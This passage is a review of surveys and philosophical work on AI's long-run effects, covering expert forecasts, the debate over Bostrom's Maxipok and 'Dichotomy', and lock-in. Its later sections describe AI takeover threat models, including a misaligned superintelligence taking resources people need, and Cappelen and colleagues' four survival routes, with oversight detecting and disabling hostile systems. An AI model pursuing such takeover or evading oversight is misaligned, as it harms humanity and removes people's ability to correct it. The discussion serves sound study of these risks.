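The experts therefore saw about a one in three chance that AI would at least match farming or industry within 15 years. The July statement described a change larger than the Industrial Revolution. Level 10 clearly fits that description, but level 9 covers changes of equal size as well as larger ones, so the experts' probability of such a change is between 11 and 35 per cent.

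Their views had shifted only a little since 2025. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The share of these experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38 to 53 per cent.

The scale measures only the size of a change. An AI that ended poverty and an AI that killed everyone could both score 10, and a level 9 change could take one year or fifteen. Murphy and colleagues also call the question "inherently subjective" and will never grade the answers against what happens.

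### What economists expect for growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year. Official and private forecasts are typically 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 per cent for the long run.

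InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports that the average economist surveyed gave a 61 per cent chance of "moderate or rapid" AI progress by 2030. If progress were rapid and AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks, the economists expected growth of about 4 per cent a year. In that case, they also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

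An economy growing by 4 per cent a year doubles in about 18 years. That would be very fast for the United States, but world output has doubled about as quickly since 2000, and the growth models that predict an explosion put it at 30 per cent a year or more. So even in their rapid scenario, these experts did not forecast a new growth mode. They disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how capable it would become. One reason for such disagreement is weak links, the tasks that AI can't speed up.

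The survey and the July statement conflict less than they appear to. A median forecast leaves out unlikely outcomes, and an economist who expects 4 per cent growth may still think a much larger change is likely enough to prepare for. The survey also ended more than four months before the statement appeared.

### How much falls between the extremes

Since 2016, surveys of AI researchers have asked whether the change would be good, which neither the Richter scale nor a growth rate measures. That year, 352 researchers, about a fifth of those invited, were asked to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide their probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answers were 20 per cent for "extremely good", 25 for "on balance good", 20 for "more or less neutral", 10 for "on balance bad" and 5 for "extremely bad", such as human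 extinction. Medians need not add up to 100, but those for the three middle outcomes total more than twice those for the two extremes.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of some of the same people. Their forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive had hardly changed, and respondents were again optimistic about its effects on humanity.

The largest survey of this kind, in autumn 2023, drew replies from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues the year before, about 15 per cent of those invited. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent. Roughly two-thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. Of the pessimists, 59 per cent gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

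LEAP's later questions concern more specific harms. In a survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate for the period to 2100 was 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly. Humanity could recover from such a loss, as it did from the Black Death, so these are not estimates of existential risk.

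Even if progress was rapid, the experts saw a 90 per cent chance of avoiding such a disaster, though they did not expect every future without one to be pleasant. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Experts also gave about a 25 per cent chance that, if progress was rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. They expected mixed effects on daily life. In the spring survey, 73 per cent thought AI would make people better at solving problems, and 68 per cent thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

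These answers don't support the view that AI will bring either paradise or ruin. Combining two opposed camps can't explain the middle outcomes in the 2016 survey either. If half the researchers had been certain of an extremely good outcome and the other half of an extremely bad one, the three middle outcomes would have received no probability.

Someone who believes in all-or-nothing outcomes could still object to the labels. Researchers probably judged "on balance good" against life today, not against the best possible future. LEAP's questions stop at 2100 or earlier, so they leave out most of the future that such a person cares about. The surveys show that many informed people expect something between the extremes, at least over the coming decades, but not whether those people are right or how much better the best future would be than a merely good one.

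### Who answered, and what they were asked

People who agree to forecast AI every month may think about it differently from those who decline. Among LEAP's first respondents, 28 per cent had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14 per cent of those invited. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worked on risks from AI. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 8 per cent of respondents but 18 per cent of invitees. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented groups and found that the main results barely changed. But this corrects only for traits that the organisers recorded. Economists who think forecasts for 2040 are worthless, for example, probably declined, and the weighting cannot account for their absence.

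LEAP asked what share of its panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for rapid was 23 per cent, which the institute first reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a reader objected that the question had not asked for a probability. Someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording in its report.

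### The experts' record

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. This made him wonder what the word "expert" meant, according to Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* AI experts also disagree widely. On questions where LEAP asked for a range, differences between experts accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. An average forecast can hide this disagreement and can also be wrong.

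So far, forecasts have mostly underestimated AI's abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, but AI experts did too. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, for example, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

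This record is a good reason to expect faster progress than the typical expert does. It is weaker evidence about AI's effects on society, because those also depend on how quickly people adopt AI and because the economists disagreed most about what capable AI would do.

Conflicts of interest are another concern, particularly with the July statement. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic when it appeared, and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Silicon Canals notes that the companies did not sign, but that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark signed in their own names. People in such jobs gain if investors believe that AI will remake the economy, but they may also have seen models that outsiders haven't. In LEAP, forecasts from people in the AI industry differed little from those of economists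 and other experts, which suggests that working in the industry has only a small effect on forecasts. However, only 20 of the 76 industry respondents in the first rounds worked for the five leading companies.

Company leaders are further from the experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts the experts' estimate of a 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 with Amodei's estimate of 25 per cent, which it describes as the chance of human extinction within a few decades. Amodei's stake in AI is a reason to check his forecasts, but it doesn't make them wrong. Todd finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about capabilities, since what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months. Nobody can yet check their forecasts of catastrophe in the same way.

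## Whether the future is all or nothing: the argument from value

Even if AI leads to something between paradise and ruin this century, as many of the surveyed experts expect, the future could still be all or nothing in the long run. A society that survives might keep improving until it is about as good as any society could be. Or the best possible future might be so good that an ordinary one is worth almost nothing by comparison. In both cases, the future would be either close to the best possible or worth very little by comparison, and improvements within either group would matter little.

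### A rule of thumb and its condition

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom pointed out that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay means that a great many good lives are never lived. He nevertheless concluded that standard utilitarians, who want as much total happiness as possible, should care more about safety than speed. If the future lasts a billion equally good years, a delay of ten million years loses only 1% of its value, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk.

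Bostrom had already proposed Maxipok in his 2002 paper on existential risks. The name comes from its advice to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He called it a rule of thumb at best. Replying to a critic in 2013, he wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and that people need a more complicated calculation if scenarios vary continuously in how good they are. He thought a sharp split was plausible, partly because many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible path over time.

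William MacAskill and Guive Assadi doubt that the split is sharp enough. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, they divide the benefit of any action x into two parts:

ΔEVx = (Px − Pb)·Kb + Px·(Kx − Kb)

ΔEVx is how much the action raises the expected value of the future, compared with a baseline, b, in which someone wastes the time or money instead. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if they take the action, and Pb is the probability if they don't. Kx and Kb are the expected values of the future in those two cases if no catastrophe happens. If a future after a catastrophe is worth zero, the expected value is Px·Kx with the action and Pb·Kb without it, and the formula divides the difference between them into two parts.

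The first part, (Px − Pb)·Kb, is the action's *existential impact*, the benefit from making catastrophe less likely. The second, Px·(Kx − Kb), is its *trajectory impact*, the benefit from making the future better if humanity avoids catastrophe. A *trajectory change* is a lasting change in how good that future is. *Past and future trajectory changes* requires such changes to be "sticky", because an improvement that soon fades has little effect on the long run.

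An invented case shows how the two parts can conflict. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that terrorists will wipe out humanity this century with an advanced biological weapon. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also entrench authoritarian rule and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make the future 5 per cent worse at every later time. Then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95·Kb:

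- existential impact: (1 − 0.99)·Kb = 0.01·Kb
- trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95·Kb − Kb) = −0.05·Kb
- total: −0.04·Kb

Following maxipok means choosing the world government, although it makes the future worse on balance. Because the government causes a 5 per cent loss, it would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5 per cent. The example proves that following the rule can lead to a bad choice, but it can't show how often this happens because its numbers are invented.

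Maxipok would be safe to follow if moderate changes like that 5 per cent loss never happened. Dichotomy is roughly the claim that they never do. More precisely, it is the claim that possible futures cluster strongly around two values, one near zero and one very high, with little probability in between, and that no action can move the future outside these clusters. Trajectory impact is then always small, so any action that does nearly as much good as possible must do most of that good by preventing catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons for believing Dichotomy.

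### Would any decent society become a near-best one?

The first reason is convergence. Civilisations may either be drawn towards the best futures or end up far from them, much as a planet's gravity either captures a passing object or lets it escape. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might eventually reach 90 per cent, because its people would keep finding and correcting their mistakes.

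AI makes this more plausible. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, notes that superintelligent advisers could clear up factual disputes and point out errors of reasoning, which cause much moral disagreement today. Great wealth might also make people more generous, because they run out of things to want for themselves while there is still good to do. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln(x) + 0.001·y, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on doing good. The next unit spent on themselves adds about 1/x, which falls to 0.001 when x reaches 1,000. All further money then goes to doing good, so someone with a million units would give away 99.9 per cent.

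But people can have selfish wants that no amount of wealth would satisfy. Some might want more years of bliss, more shrines to themselves, or more than their rivals have. Others might spend everything on a mistaken ideology. Today's billionaires are weak evidence that wealth alone is not enough to make people generous. At a 5 per cent return, their combined $16 trillion would earn $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income.

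Better advice may not produce agreement either. If there are objective moral truths, they could be so strange that people would avoid learning them, or would learn them and not care. If there are none, people who start with different values have no obvious reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who want to maximise happiness would have to agree on what happiness is and which kinds of mind produce it most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people who agree today to two walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot. The walkers are bound to be close together now, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles.

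Past moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, supports convergence less than it seems to. People today judge past values by modern ones, so they will think values have improved. Also, many groups that gained rights fought for them, which chickens can't do and digital minds couldn't do if their makers designed them never to complain.

*Beyond Existential Risk* adds the case of an immortal dictator who rules the world. Society could then be anything from wonderful to horrific, depending on what the dictator wants. One commenter replied that people who sincerely want to do what is right, but don't yet know what that is, should come to agree as they pool their evidence. That may be true, but it helps only if such people hold most of the power.

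These objections show that convergence is far from certain, but not that it is unlikely. MacAskill once estimated that a future in which humanity survives would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of what it could, later raised this to nearly 10 per cent, and then settled on 5 to 10 per cent. But an average of 7 per cent could mean either that every surviving society achieves about 7 per cent, or that 7 per cent of them achieve nearly everything and the rest almost nothing. The second possibility is close to Dichotomy.

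### Is there a limit to how good the future can be?

Another reason to believe Dichotomy is that a near-best future may be easy to reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, without war or environmental destruction. They measure value with gambles. One future is twice as good as another if a 50 per cent chance of the first and a 50 per cent chance of extinction is as good as the second for certain. Most people would much rather have the common-sense utopia for certain than a 10 per cent chance of the best possible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. This implies that the common-sense utopia is worth more than a tenth of the best possible future.

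A theory of value with an upper limit would explain the preference. In one such theory, the value of an outcome is

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

where each v is one individual's wellbeing and f rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. If f is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), total wellbeing of 2 gives a value of 0.964, and total wellbeing of 4 gives 0.999. Doubling everyone's wellbeing then adds less than 4 per cent, so most good futures are about equally good.

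This supports Dichotomy only if the ceiling on value is low enough for most surviving societies to come close to it, but high enough for the world today to be far below it. If the present world were already near the ceiling, humanity's survival would add little further value.

If the universe contains many other civilisations, everything humanity could ever do is a small addition to a vast total. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough range, so doubling humanity's contribution would nearly double the value it adds. The ceiling on value would then no longer make good futures about equal. A theory can avoid this by applying the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think such theories have serious problems of their own.

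The most damaging objection is that a limit on how good the future can be seems reasonable, but a limit on how bad it can be does not, because ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad. If a good future on one planet is close to the upper limit, while a terrible one could fill the roughly 10²² star systems within reach, then the worst future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a tiny probability of the worst future would make humanity's survival bad on average. A person who accepted this theory might have to favour extinction, the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

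A commenter doubted that the future would contain many lives worse than death, since beings who could end their lives would do so. This is a reason to think such a future less likely, but its probability would have to be below 1 in 10²² to defeat the argument, and nobody can be that sure that every suffering being will be free to die. A low ceiling on value therefore does little to support Dichotomy unless people also accept a limit on how bad suffering can get.

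### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

The remaining argument for Dichotomy, which doesn't depend on convergence or a ceiling, supposes that one way of using matter and energy produces far more value than any other. This might be running the happiest possible minds on the most efficient computers. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical best product "valorium". A civilisation that makes it would have a future so good that a future without it would be worth almost nothing by comparison. More precisely, they suppose that the best uses are more than a thousand times as good as the average of the other positive uses that people are likely to choose.

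The word *likely* matters because people don't choose among possible arrangements of matter at random. Almost all of those arrangements are worthless, but almost no arrangement of metal is a working car either, and car companies still make working cars.

The evidence about human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt before an epileptic fit were worth ten years of life or more. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But a factor of two is far short of a thousand, which would take about ten doublings.

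Studies of perception suggest smaller differences. People's sense of brightness or loudness rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus increases the sensation by the same amount. Pleasure may work similarly within one kind of experience, although some kinds could still be far better than others. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either is vastly better than eating ice cream.

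People can also test their intuitions by choosing between two options. The first is ten years that are always as good as their best moments so far. The second is a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best experience any being could have, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. Preferring the first option implies that the best possible experience is less than a thousand times as good as the best a person has known. But people may be unable to imagine the second option, and human brains didn't evolve to be as happy as possible.

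MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided, which seems right, since nearly all the evidence comes from one species. The argument also assumes that endless copies of the best thing keep adding value. In Forethought's *The Saturation View*, MacAskill objects that nearly all impartial theories of population ethics would recommend filling galaxies with copies of one blissful experience, and he proposes a theory meant to avoid this. If variety matters, there may be no single valorium to maximise. The best future could still be hard to reach, because people would have to find the right variety.

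### Divided resources and uncertain theories

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of the universe. If the groups that make valorium hold 30 per cent of the resources, the future would have about 30 per cent of the possible value, and their share could also be higher or lower. This division could last, because attacking a distant star system may be much harder than defending it.

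Groups could also trade. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a case in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. Trade could raise the value of divided futures towards the maximum and bring back something like Dichotomy. But trade works well only if the groups want different things and don't threaten to harm what the others care about.

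One commenter argued that division among a huge number of independent groups supports Dichotomy. The good and bad groups would average out, so all surviving futures would be worth about the same and extinction would be the only thing left to prevent. The arithmetic is correct. If each group has a 30 per cent chance of using its resources well, the share that does so typically varies by about 14 percentage points with ten groups, but by only 1.4 points with a thousand.

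But the groups would probably not be independent. They might all use similar AI systems, or inherit ideas that were popular when people began to settle space. Someone who influenced those systems or ideas might raise every group's chance from 30 to 33 per cent, which would make the whole future 10 per cent better. Dividing the future among many small groups therefore restores Dichotomy only if nobody can affect what the groups have in common.

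*Beyond Existential Risk* also argues from uncertainty. Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a limit or whether valorium exists. If someone gives some weight to theories on which the value of futures forms two clusters and some to theories on which it is spread out, their combined view includes plenty of futures of middling value.

This could fail if much more is at stake when Dichotomy is true. Suppose someone gives 90 per cent credence to the view that the best uses of resources are 10 times as good as ordinary ones, and 10 per cent to the view that they are 1,000 times as good. If ordinary uses are worth the same on both views, the first view adds 9 to the expected value of the best uses and the second adds 100, so the less likely view dominates. But a view with a factor of 100,000 would then dominate both, unless the person thought it at least a hundred times less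 likely than the factor of 1,000. The same reasoning would then apply to a factor of ten billion. MacAskill and Assadi reasonably take this as a sign that the method of comparison is flawed, though philosophers have not agreed on a replacement.

### Would smaller changes last?

Someone could reject Dichotomy and still keep Maxipok by arguing that the effects of wars, dictatorships, reforms and everything else short of a catastrophe eventually fade. Few people today can trace how the struggles of ancient Egypt's dynasties affect their lives, though those struggles may have seemed momentous at the time.

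This objection is awkward for people who regard an AI takeover as a lasting loss. A takeover would probably leave a civilisation run by AI, so they have to believe that such a civilisation would be worse than a human one far into the future. If they can judge that, they can hardly refuse on principle to judge whether a democratic superpower would leave a better future than an authoritarian one.

Human extinction may also matter less to the long-term future than it seems. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is more than a 50 per cent chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he sees about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. At 50 per cent each, the chance that the region stays empty is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. If the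 replacements would be as good as humanity, preventing extinction is worth about 75 per cent less than it first appears. These are guesses about events with no precedent, but they show that the usual argument depends on assuming that nothing of similar value would replace humanity.

The main reply to the objection is that AI could remove what has made history changeable. Rulers die, their heirs disagree with them, and rivals or new inventions overturn their plans. A ruler who could copy his own mind might staff the army and the police with the copies. People might also design their digital and biological successors to share their values, so a dictator would not need to watch for rebels. Once scientists had discovered nearly everything, new technology would stop upsetting the balance of power. *AGI and lock in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, concludes that artificial general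 intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across mental tasks, could make it feasible for institutions to pursue chosen values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

A group could make its power permanent in stages. For example, a government sure of ten years in office could use them to secure another twenty, then use those years to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", so the decisive moment could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

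History gives good evidence that rulers would try. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 their religion had permanently disappeared from Europe. But the religious unity the Church wanted lasted less than two more centuries, until the Reformation. The case fits the usual pattern, in which destroying a rival is easier than preserving one's own system.

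The argument for lock-in therefore depends on technology that doesn't exist yet, not on precedent. A commenter on *Beyond Existential Risk* pointed out that even an AI with fixed goals would keep learning, and new evidence could change how it pursued those goals or what its concepts meant. An AI that enforced a law on "persons" for a million years would have to keep deciding what counts as a person. This drift makes perfect lock-in doubtful, but it doesn't make the starting point irrelevant, because space could still end up divided among whoever settled it first.

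MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Neither estimate comes from a testable model. Still, the case for lasting effects is strong enough to refute the claim that only catastrophes have them. It is a weaker guide to action, because knowing that an effect will last helps people decide what to do only if they can also predict whether it will be good or bad.

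### How much room is there for improvement?

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) compares two ways of improving the long-term future, increasing *Surviving* and increasing *Flourishing*. *Surviving* is the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe this century. *Flourishing* is how good the future will be if humanity does avoid it, as a percentage of the best it could feasibly achieve. The expected value of the future is the product of the two.

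If Surviving is 80 per cent and Flourishing is 10 per cent, making survival certain gains 20 per cent × 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible future. Making the surviving future perfect gains 80 per cent × 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe. The ratio grows quickly as Surviving rises and Flourishing falls.

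| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

This comparison covers the size of each problem but not how hard it is to solve. Nobody knows what a perfect future would be like, let alone how to bring one about, whereas some ways of reducing extinction risk are fairly concrete. MacAskill considers this difference the strongest argument against his view and concludes only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar importance.

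The low figures for Flourishing come largely from the idea that value is a product of many factors, so one serious mistake could lose most of it. A society might have to be right about how to treat digital minds, how many people there should be, how to divide up space, and many other questions. For example, if it must get five things right and has an independent 50 per cent chance with each, it has about a 3 per cent chance of getting all five.

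Carl Shulman, replying to MacAskill and Moorhouse, objected that if the future is so fragile, fixing one factor achieves very little because others will still go wrong. He argued that the most valuable worlds to protect would be those in which people reliably get things right, perhaps through better reasoning and bargaining, so preventing a disaster that derails such a world would do more good than fixing one factor. MacAskill replied that this holds for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five. Moorhouse added that people could also make the factors tend to go well or badly together. If each of five factors has a 50 per cent chance of going well, the chance that all five do is 3 per cent when they are independent, but 50 per cent when a society that gets one right always gets the others right too. A habit of careful reflection before permanent decisions might link the factors in this way.

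Shulman's point is good, and it narrows the disagreement between the two camps. A tyranny that prevented people from correcting their mistakes would wreck many factors at once, and preventing a permanent tyranny already counts as reducing existential risk.

### How much of Maxipok is left?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also co-wrote *The Choice Transition*, replied that a heuristic can be more or less useful than other rules, but not false. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi attack a stronger version of Maxipok than Bostrom held, and then recommend other priorities without showing that pursuing them would work better. His reply is largely fair, since one case in which Maxipok fails doesn't refute it as a rule of thumb. But some advocates have treated existential risk as the only thing that matters for the long-term future, and MacAskill and Assadi's objections do count against them.

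Cotton-Barratt also finds plausible a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that predictably push the future away from its best course leave it less than 10 per cent as good as it would otherwise have been. Those lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes, and Maxipok would already recommend preventing them. The *Better Futures* essays support him more than they seem to, because if a near-best future is a narrow target, a lock-in that misses it may lose nearly all of the future's value. On that view, much of the disagreement is about what people think of when they hear "existential risk", which tends to be extinction and AI takeover, and much less often property rights in space.

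Some disagreement remains. Cotton-Barratt accepts that there are exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. The loss in that case is 50 per cent, which is far too large to ignore but below his threshold for a catastrophe.

Another argument for Maxipok is that people can agree on it. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they would struggle to agree on which values should last forever. This is a real advantage, though people who agree on the aim may still disagree about the means. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* complained that nobody knows whether slowing AI down would reduce the risk, or whether responsible developers should keep going to stay ahead of reckless ones.

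Rivals might also accept some measures that don't commit them to any particular future. A treaty on digital minds or space could expire unless its members renewed it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying large-scale space settlement, because almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system and the first division of them could last. Such measures serve what MacAskill calls "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions thoughtfully. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a philosopher asked why anyone should aim at a narrow target that they will probably miss when they could steer towards a very good and resilient society. Viatopia comes close to that alternative, since people can work towards it without knowing the final destination.

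Moorhouse also argued in the same thread that a future with only a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value could be far happier than anything people have known, even though it sounds barren. On a theory that counts every galaxy, even the common-sense utopia falls in the "near-worthless" group. Few people who say that AI will bring either survival or destruction would call a world of a hundred billion happy people destruction.

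Dichotomy is therefore too uncertain to justify focusing only on preventing catastrophe. Maxipok remains a sensible default when a measure reduces the risk of extinction without affecting much else, as a better vaccine might. It is least reliable when a measure also concentrates power, because reducing the risk that way may determine who rules afterward.

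## Scenario and discourse studies: outcomes between survival and destruction

Dichotomy is a claim about how much different futures are worth. Public debate about AI mostly uses a cruder pair of outcomes, in which humanity either survives superintelligent AI or doesn't. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue bluntly that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods and knowledge like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so they can't choose exactly what aims a system will end up with. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI far more capable than people, with aims even slightly different from theirs, would take the energy and materials it could use and leave too little for people to live on. They think this would happen even if the AI didn't hate anyone, and that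 nobody could stop it.

This prediction applies only if someone builds such a system, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a ban. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which makes the same case more briefly in *The Problem*. One reader replied that doom was not clearly the default. Much of the disagreement is about whether it is, because that determines which side has the burden of proof.

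### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) argue that stories of human survival are speculative too, in reply to sceptics who often dismiss stories of extinction as speculation. They begin with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and they describe four ways this could happen.

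- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and nobody can build such systems.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: the systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that would.

Each of these routes to survival faces a difficulty. A technical plateau looks less likely because money and talent are pouring into AI, progress continues, and METR measured an acceleration at Anthropic. A ban needs worldwide agreement, but every country would gain by breaking it. Alignment may fail because people and AI systems would compete for resources, and because people plan to keep the systems under control. Oversight has to work for the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider. Even if it cut the yearly risk to one in a thousand, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting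 a thousand years.

The probability of destruction is the probability that all four fail. Suppose someone gives a technical plateau a 10 per cent chance. If that fails, they give a ban 20 per cent. If both fail, they give alignment 50 per cent, and if alignment fails too, they give oversight 40 per cent. The chances of failure are then 90, 80, 50 and 60 per cent, so the probability of destruction is

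0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216, or 21.6 per cent

The table gives this result and four others from the paper. Each percentage for a way to survive is conditional on the ways to its left having failed.

| View | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
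| Most hope in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Most hope in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These figures are illustrative, and they are mainly useful for showing how confident an optimist has to be. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 per cent chance must still give alignment and oversight together at least 75 per cent to keep the risk of destruction at or below 5 per cent. The method does little to narrow the estimate of risk, since the table's results range from one in ten thousand to two in three.

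The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list may be incomplete. For example, friendly superintelligent systems might keep hostile ones in check. If this fifth possibility had a 30 per cent chance of saving humanity after the other four had failed, the 21.6 per cent would fall to about 15 per cent. Any omitted way to survive makes the calculated risk too high. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper limit, but doubt that the true risk is much lower. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will miss a party from the chances of illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. However, people can draw on experience of many guests missing parties, while nobody has seen what happens to a civilisation that develops superintelligence.

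Svarc's *Defending Alignment* argues that conflict between AI and humanity need not end in humanity's destruction. Nation-states have long-term goals, favour some people over others and often clash, yet they seldom try to wipe each other out. An AI could likewise want some power without wanting all of it, just as a parent needs some money to raise a child but may not gain by pursuing ever more. Cappelen and colleagues answer that states keep the peace partly by deterrence, which works only if each side can hurt the other, and humanity might be unable to hurt a superintelligence. This is a good reply if one system is far ahead of everyone, but if many systems have similar power, some might deter others on humanity's behalf. Cappelen and colleagues also sketch a case in which friendly and hostile systems bargain, and people end up with a share of the world's resources in proportion to the friendly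 ones. Humanity would then survive but lose much of what it had hoped for. They add that the systems might fight instead, or that the friendly ones might be weaker.

The figures depend as much on the definition of "destroy" as on the probabilities. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Many people would call such a world a catastrophe, and someone who counted it as destruction could accept every other step of the argument and reach a much higher probability of destruction. The calculation also doesn't measure how good life would be in the 78.4 per cent of cases in which humanity survives.

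### Collapse without a superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a catastrophe with one overwhelming cause. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the *decisive* hypothesis and contrasts it with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. The accumulative hypothesis doesn't require any single AI system to be superintelligent or hostile. Climate change is a partial model, because tiny individual emissions of greenhouse gas add up to a large total.

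In her main example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens, criminals break into household devices, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Working institutions might have limited the blackout to a brief disruption, but people no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

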